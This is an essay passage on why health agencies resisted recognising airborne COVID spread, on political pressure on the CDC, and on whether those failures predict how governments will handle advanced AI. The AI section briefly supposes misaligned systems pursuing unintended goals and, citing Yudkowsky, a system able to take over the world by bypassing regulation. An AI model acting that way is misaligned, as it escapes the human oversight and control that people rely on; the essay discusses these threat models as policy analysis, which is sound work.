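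Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, put much of the blame on a doctrine about a century old. In 1910 the American health official Charles Chapin, who was fighting the old belief that bad air carried disease, argued that infections passed mainly by touch and by large droplets that soon fall to the ground. Later guidance put the boundary between falling droplets and floating particles at 5 microns, when it is closer to 100. Officials also took infection at close range as proof of droplets, although floating particles are thickest near the person who breathes them out. The profession came to assume that infections spread by droplets, and it kept to this mistaken theory while waiting for very strong proof against it.

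The paper also lists motives closer to the ones Alexander describes. Health bodies feared the budgetary, legal and labour consequences of calling the virus airborne. Governments preferred handwashing, which people do for themselves, to the expense of ventilating public buildings. One government's adviser privately asked for an approach that would let officials save face. Fear of legal trouble discouraged a warning in this case, but it leads WebMD to add more of them, so defensive advice can contain too few warnings or too many.

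*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) compares the WHO with Britain, Canada and Japan. Most members of the WHO's expert group on infection control were hospital clinicians who put great weight on randomised trials. When 238 scientists signed an open letter on airborne spread in July 2020, one member of the WHO's infection prevention committee dismissed most of them as chemists, engineers and owners of ventilation companies. In April 2021 the expert group's chair still wanted much stronger evidence before policy changed.

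A dispute in Quebec suggests that many such people meant what they said. In June 2020 the province's director of public health barred health workers from wearing N95 respirators except during certain procedures. A shortage can't fully explain this, because the health minister later confirmed that there were enough respirators. The nurses' union went to a labour tribunal and won in March 2021. Afterwards 109 health professionals, most with infectious disease backgrounds, published a letter disputing the science behind the ruling. Anyone who privately agreed with the nurses could have declined to sign.

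Japan's officials also had jobs to lose, yet on 9 March 2020, before the evidence was complete, the government told people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close conversation. Greenhalgh and colleagues think it helped that Japanese science was more open to other disciplines and less attached to randomised trials. Alexander could reply that the virologist behind the advice kept a low public profile and so was less exposed than Fauci. But the prime minister personally backed the message, and it became national policy.

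Greenhalgh co-wrote both papers and has argued for airborne spread herself, so she is judging her opponents, though fairly generously. In *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* (2021), she says that most of them hold their views sincerely and should not be dismissed as ideological cranks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026), which is independent of both camps, found that early British guidance wrongly assumed the virus spread by contact and failed to consider airborne spread properly. The public did not see every disagreement. BBC News' *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told* describes minutes from December 2020 that appear to show members of the group behind the guidance at odds over better masks.

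On this evidence, scientific doctrine explains more of the delay than politics does. Most officials already believed the theory, and cost and embarrassment gave them more reasons to keep it.

### What happened to the advice on choirs

Politics played a larger part in American advice on religious services. In May 2020 the CDC published a report on an outbreak in a choir and suggested that droplets or shared surfaces had spread the virus. Later analysis pointed to airborne spread, but the CDC was still right to discourage singing. That same month, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021), the Trump White House removed a recommendation to limit choir singing from the CDC's guidance for churches because officials did not want to alienate evangelical Christians.

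Jay Butler, the CDC deputy director who had to update the guidance, told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that he feared some of the changes could put lives at risk, KEYT reported. He is a documented example of the official Alexander imagined, who knew better than his agency's advice. The subcommittee found that political appointees had also interfered with guidance on testing, restaurants, polling places and a meatpacking plant. Robert Redfield, then the CDC's director, accepted that they had "compromised" the agency's guidance more than once. The Day's *CDC officials describe intense pressure, job threats from Trump White House* reports that Redfield and others described bullying and threats to their jobs. Nancy Messonnier, who gave the CDC's blunt public warning on 25 February 2020, learned that it had angered the president, according to CNN's *Probe’s evidence shows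 Trump team’s interference with CDC during pandemic*.

Outside pressure on the CDC continued after the administration changed. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* quotes Redfield's successor, Rochelle Walensky, confirming that a teachers' union had suggested edits to the agency's guidance on reopening schools, including a trigger for closing them again. Democrats ran the earlier inquiry and Republicans the later one, so each party was investigating the other's conduct. A suggested edit is also much milder than a threat to someone's job. Even so, the two episodes fit Alexander's claim that anyone who holds the post will face such pressure.

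### Weyl's case for letting the public in

Weyl, whose debate with Alexander helped prompt the essay, designs auctions and other formal rules for collective decisions. He thinks experts who rely on such rules tend to treat their own way of reasoning as uniquely unbiased. He also thinks they should justify themselves in terms that people who think differently can accept. He objected when Alexander called school desegregation a technocratic success, because that description leaves out decades of activism by the communities concerned.

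Weyl and Alexander also disagreed about an auction of broadband spectrum, for which Weyl had wanted a particular pricing rule. In their exchange on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that officials included the rule in their first draft but later removed it, perhaps under pressure from companies that stood to profit. Weyl hoped to explain the issue to the public so that people would demand the better design, but Alexander expected such a debate to turn into party slogans, with nobody following the mathematics.

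In the WebMD essay, Alexander grants that public feedback sometimes improves a plan, but he thinks every channel for feedback is also a way to attack the planner. He suggests that the best pandemic plan might come from locking Mowshowitz in a cave where no lobbyist could reach him.

The changes to the advice on choirs support Alexander, but the airborne case supports Weyl. The WHO's experts were fairly insulated from the engineers and nurses who disagreed with them, and the outsiders were right. In Quebec, the nurses prevailed only because a tribunal would hear them. The auction gives Alexander little support either, because if companies did get the rule removed, they did so without a public debate. Much seems to depend on what people must do to change a plan. The White House could simply delete a recommendation, while the tribunal made both sides defend their evidence.

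### Officials who know better and officials who reason badly

Alexander's two explanations make different predictions. If the problem is pressure on legible experts, officials' private opinions would be better than their public statements. They would take precautions at home that they do not recommend in public, and speak more freely in retirement or in an anonymous survey. If the problem is that experts wait for proof, their private opinions would be as bad as their public ones, and protecting them from politicians would change little.

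Butler fits the first prediction. The Quebec letter fits the second, as do the infectious disease experts who, in a March 2020 survey, forecast about a sixth of the cases that followed. Those experts had little to lose by giving a higher number.

The two explanations can also overlap. Alexander suspects that some directors avoid forming opinions they could not voice, because that is mentally easier. Politics would then shape their private views as well as their public ones, so an official's sincerity does not rule out political pressure. Comparing officials with people who have the same training but no high post to protect can help separate the two explanations. Many of those people seem to have made the same mistake about airborne spread, which again suggests that the mistake came from doctrine.

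Alexander later came closer to this view. In *On Priesthoods*, posted on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, he describes professions such as medicine as communities that separate themselves from the public and from commerce. Doctors care far more about their standing with other doctors than about fame or money. This keeps most of them honest, but it also means that when an appealing bad idea gets in, they adopt it together and ignore outsiders who object. He is writing about political fashions, but the WHO's infection specialists behaved in much the same way towards the engineers.

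Alexander still thinks that doctors are good at working out which medicines work and that journalists are far more reliable than random YouTubers. But he no longer trusts the professions on anything close to politics, and he warns that their mistakes all lean in the same direction. In 2021 he wanted to shut his best expert in a cave. In 2025 he still defended isolating the professions from public opinion, but he also thought this had removed a check on their bad ideas.

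## Whether the failures on COVID predict failure on AI

Within months of the first lockdowns, people who worry about advanced AI were using the pandemic to guess how governments would handle it. Most of the guesses were gloomy. The reasoning has four steps:

1. COVID-19 was an easier test than advanced AI will be.
2. Governments and health agencies failed it.
3. The causes of the failure are general, so they will also operate when the danger is AI.
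4. Governments will therefore probably fail on AI.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen called the coronavirus "x-risk on easy mode". An x-risk, or existential risk, is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Respected people had warned of a pandemic for decades, anyone could understand the threat, officials could watch the case count rise, and cheap measures halted the virus in some places. Gwern expected AI to be harder in all these respects. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), his essay on the language model GPT-3, he asks how anyone can talk seriously about government AI projects "in the shadow of coronavirus".

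Yudkowsky argued along similar lines in 2021, in a long typed discussion about AI risk with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Ngo asked how he thought governments would respond, and Yudkowsky's main guess was that they wouldn't. He thought it more than 50 per cent likely that any given government would prepare no better for AI than it had for pandemics before 2020, or for mortgage defaults before 2007. If governments did react, he expected them to do "exactly the wrong thing, in some unpredictable specific way". He had in mind the Food and Drug Administration, which stopped hospitals from using their own COVID tests while the CDC's official tests were giving bad results.

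Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came closer to testing the argument. In early 2021 he urged people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, to campaign for sensible policy on biological risks as a practice run for AI. An obvious target was gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make a pathogen more infectious or deadly. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he reports that they had achieved "approximately nothing".

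A warning shot is a limited disaster that shows a larger danger of the same kind is real. Soares thinks the pandemic was about as strong a warning shot as anyone could ask for, and that the only people with a stake in gain-of-function research were a few scientists who found it interesting. AI developers have enormous sums at stake. If governments would not stop gain-of-function research, he sees little reason to expect them to stop AI development.

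### How alike the two problems are

Victoria Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, considers whether AI would be safer if it arrived gradually. She borrows a definition of "slow takeoff" in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year. A slow takeoff should let people learn from earlier systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem.

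Krakovna thinks the pandemic offered all these advantages and that most institutions wasted them. Governments had some experience from SARS, but its lessons did not carry over because people without symptoms could spread the new virus. Western countries had at least a month's warning, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing. In March 2020, people were still calling the virus no worse than flu. She concludes that a slow takeoff may be little safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

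Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the two problems differ in ways that make success on AI more likely. Most institutions took about two months to act on the virus, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for an epidemic but would be fast enough if they have years to respond to AI. He also expects the root causes of misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) to appear first in weaker systems and to change little as the systems grow more powerful, so developers can fix them beforehand. He thought governments could only limit the damage from a new virus, and that the pandemic had brought problems nobody had faced before.

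Other readers challenged the last point by listing simple, familiar problems that governments had botched anyway, and Shah agreed with them. Krakovna added that planners could have foreseen the shortage of protective equipment, and that governments can prevent some pandemics by limiting contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory security. Shah's point about time is stronger, though he acknowledged that without a sudden crisis, governments might never enter the emergency mode that finally made them act in March 2020.

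The pandemic was plainly an easier danger to recognise than AI, which is the kind of difficulty Gwern's list covers. It may still have been harder in terms of how long people had to respond, which is Shah's main concern. An agency that needs two months to change its position could do badly against a virus but adequately against a threat that builds up over ten years, provided it recognises the threat at all.

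### How badly governments failed

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020) collects early pandemic forecasts that proved too gloomy. On 1 March 2020 Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, predicted that half the world would catch the virus and that between 190 and 760 million people would die. By June, Good Judgment, the superforecasters' organisation, gave only a 1 per cent chance of more than 80 million deaths. Part of the gap arose because early data overstated how many patients would need a hospital. But forecasters also underestimated how strongly people would react. British behavioural scientists advising the government were almost certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected.

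Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had made the same mistake himself. He had not realised that lockdowns were an option, and thought the virus would "rip through everything". So he had been too pessimistic about how governments would respond to COVID, the same case he was using to support pessimism.

The 2020 post explains the strong reaction as a control system, like a thermostat. *R* is the average number of people each infected person infects. When cases rise, frightened people stay at home and *R* falls, and when cases fall, they go out again and *R* rises. This tends to hold *R* near 1 even where the government has no plan. If 1,000 people are infected, the fifth round of transmission would produce 243,000 new infections at an *R* of 3, 1,000 at an *R* of 1, and roughly 170 at an *R* of 0.7, which is about what European lockdowns achieved.

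Shah used this to answer people who treat COVID as straightforward proof of incompetence. He argued that people had cut deaths from COVID to a fraction of what they might have been, so anyone who reasons by simple analogy from the pandemic should expect them to prevent the worst of an AI disaster too. He did not accept this reasoning himself. The argument is consistent with Alexander's view in the WebMD essay that officials were late but useful.

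Results also varied widely by country. New Zealand and Germany suppressed their first waves by copying some parts of China's policy, though the economist Robin Hanson had warned against expecting much from partial imitation. This variation makes it hard to blame the failures on a defect that all modern governments share. But it may be little comfort with AI if the least careful country or company sets the level of danger for everyone. New Zealand could close its borders to a virus, but that would not protect it from a dangerous AI system built elsewhere.

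The reaction to COVID also depended on feedback. People changed their behaviour as deaths mounted, while most of the possible deaths were still avoidable. The post acknowledges that such reactions don't help when success depends on planning ahead. Frightened voters and officials might well rein in AI if it did its damage gradually and in public, but they would have no earlier failure to react to if the first serious one were also the last, as Yudkowsky fears.

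### Whether the causes carry over

In the comments on Soares's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander and others, gives the only objection he finds viable. A government is large and varied enough to fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, so the single example of COVID does not settle much. He suggests this leaves perhaps a 10 per cent hope of sane policy on AI, and asks for cases where governments handled something harder than COVID well.

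Other commenters proposed the bans on chemical weapons and on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Kaj Sotala recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons were not very effective in modern war, and manufacturers had good substitutes for CFCs. Nuclear weapons are a better example, because many more governments want them than have them. The sceptics replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and could pressure smaller states, whereas AI is hugely profitable and the great powers want it for themselves. That is a good reason to expect AI to be harder still. But Kokotajlo claimed only that governments had already managed a harder task while failing at an easier one, which is true if slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was a greater achievement than banning gain-of-function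 research would be.

Soares argues from the bad result and says little about its causes. Alexander's essays describe specific causes, some of which would carry over to AI better than others. Waiting for proof would carry over very well, because nobody can run a trial of whether a superhuman AI would kill everyone. An official who insists on conclusive evidence could wait until it is too late. Pressure on legible experts would probably carry over too, since AI companies have more money at stake than the industries in Alexander's hypothetical about a senator.

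The droplet doctrine, which caused much of the delay over airborne spread, was a mistake about one question in one profession and would not carry over to AI. AI researchers may have mistaken doctrines of their own, but the history of infection control doesn't show what they are. Since the delay was one of the best-documented failures on COVID, the lack of an obvious counterpart in AI to its cause considerably weakens the inference from COVID.

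Shah and Evan Hubinger, also a safety researcher, objected to Soares on different grounds. They had hoped mainly that a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI companies. Two other commenters, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who also went on to co-write *AI 2027*, quickly put numbers on the chances:

| | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | under 10% | 75% |
| People respond usefully | 80% | 50% (a good plan exists) × 35% (its backers have the influence to carry it out) |
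| The response is enough | 70% | 5% |
| All of these | under 5.6% | about 0.7% |

The two totals are not strictly comparable, because Lifland was estimating how often a warning shot would save a world that was otherwise doomed. Larsen and Lifland disagree about almost every step, and another commenter offered to bet against Larsen's 80 per cent. Still, neither Larsen nor Lifland expected warning shots to save humanity very often, even with companies included.

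### Alexander's reply to Tyler Cowen

Alexander himself applied his 2020 reasoning to AI in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The economist Tyler Cowen had written on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw the printing press's effects. Cowen called extinction a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and thought society should go ahead with AI.

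Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen with AI, it will be fine. He replies that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could say what it would do, but it would be odd to conclude that it was harmless. He compares Cowen's reasoning to that of doctors who waited for proof during the pandemic. In his telling, they found no study of whether the new coronavirus could pass between people, announced that there was "no evidence" of it, and opposed quarantine on that basis.

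Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 per cent and challenged Cowen to name a figure. A risk that high easily justifies a precaution as minor as wearing a mask, but slowing AI down could delay new medicines and a great deal of wealth. Nobody knows how much a given rule would reduce the danger, a gap that the essay on masks also had. Cowen's examples of fire and the printing press make most sense as a claim about what people lose by holding back, but Alexander answers only Cowen's argument about probability.

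Alexander also warns against settling how dangerous AI is by picking a precedent. Major inventions have never killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero, but more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which by his count suggests a risk near 100 per cent. Rationalists call trading precedents like this "reference class tennis". The argument from COVID to AI has the same problem, since the response to ozone depletion would support a more optimistic forecast. Each side needs to show why its precedent is the closer match.

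In 2025 Alexander reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. He took the danger very seriously, but counted himself among the people in AI safety who are less sure of disaster and are looking for incremental measures.

Alexander ends his reply to Cowen by joking that American society, which is designed for "excellence at strangling innovation", finally faces a problem that only obstructionists, overactive regulators and people who hate everything new can solve.

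### Too much caution or too little

The joke has a serious basis. Fear of blame often makes institutions too cautious, as when WebMD warns about everything. If officials were that cautious about AI, they would slow it down, and people who fear AI might welcome that whatever the motive.

Ngo had put a similar idea to Yudkowsky, who took the pandemic as a lesson in incompetence. Ngo said one could also learn from it that governments will restrict new technologies "even at colossal expense" to avoid a small risk of great harm. He later pointed to the opposition to nuclear power, vaccines and genetic engineering. He thought Yudkowsky was choosing only the pessimistic interpretations, and did not present this alternative as his own forecast.

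Yudkowsky called the idea "absurdly, absurdly optimistic". He replied that an agency that really wanted to avoid great harm would have worried less about a few bad results from hospital tests and more about an epidemic spreading while tests were scarce. He added that a government quick to restrict dangerous technology would have joined a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, but no such ban existed.

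The record on that research is more mixed than either Soares or Yudkowsky suggests. The United States suspended funding for some of it from 2014 to 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind. The order came five years after the pandemic began and falls far short of a worldwide ban, but "approximately nothing" is no longer a fair description.

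Officials can be strict about tests and lax about experiments if they mainly fear blame for what they personally approve. The FDA had to authorise a hospital's test, so a faulty test would have been the FDA's mistake. A research agency approves thousands of grants, often on the advice of scientists in the same field, and it may be impossible to trace an outbreak to any one of them. Excess caution is therefore most likely where a known official must give approval.

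AI companies can mostly train a new model without such permission, but they are more likely to need it to use the model in medicine or construction. Yudkowsky expects this pattern. He told Ngo that regulation already prevents people from building cheap houses and getting new vaccines quickly, and that useful AI would run into the same barriers. A system capable of taking over the world, he argued, would bypass them. If he is right, an obstructive society could lose many of the benefits of AI and still face most of the danger.

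### Pressures on AI experts

Gwern had already accused AI researchers of behaving like health officials. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he writes that their comments on AI risk are meaningless, because they would say the same reassuring things whether or not the danger was real. He says they speak with a "voice of authority" but give no numerical predictions and worry about their public image. Alexander describes these same faults across his two essays.

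That charge is less accurate now in one respect. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent experts can evidently talk about the danger in general, but it is harder to tell how frankly they can discuss the systems their own companies are building.

Experts also have reputations to protect. Krakovna observes that people who dismiss the risks of advanced AI often look prudent, while those who call for early action look panicked. An expert who warns early therefore takes a personal risk, as the central banker does by loosening money, even if no politician or lawyer objects.

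In his reply to Cowen, Alexander cites a survey suggesting that the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. This figure is consistent with both of his explanations. Researchers who give it in a survey but sound reassuring in public could be responding to pressure. They could also believe the figure, round it down to nothing and feel no need to raise the alarm, which is the mistake Alexander described in 2020.

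Reluctance to give numbers does not prove pressure either. Gwern notes that by December 2020 almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly what larger language models would be able to do. But Yudkowsky, who had no official post to lose, was reluctant too. When Ngo asked him how likely it was that some unexpected development would save humanity, he said he did not find a number especially helpful there and would probably not publish one. When pressed, he said it was below 10 per cent.
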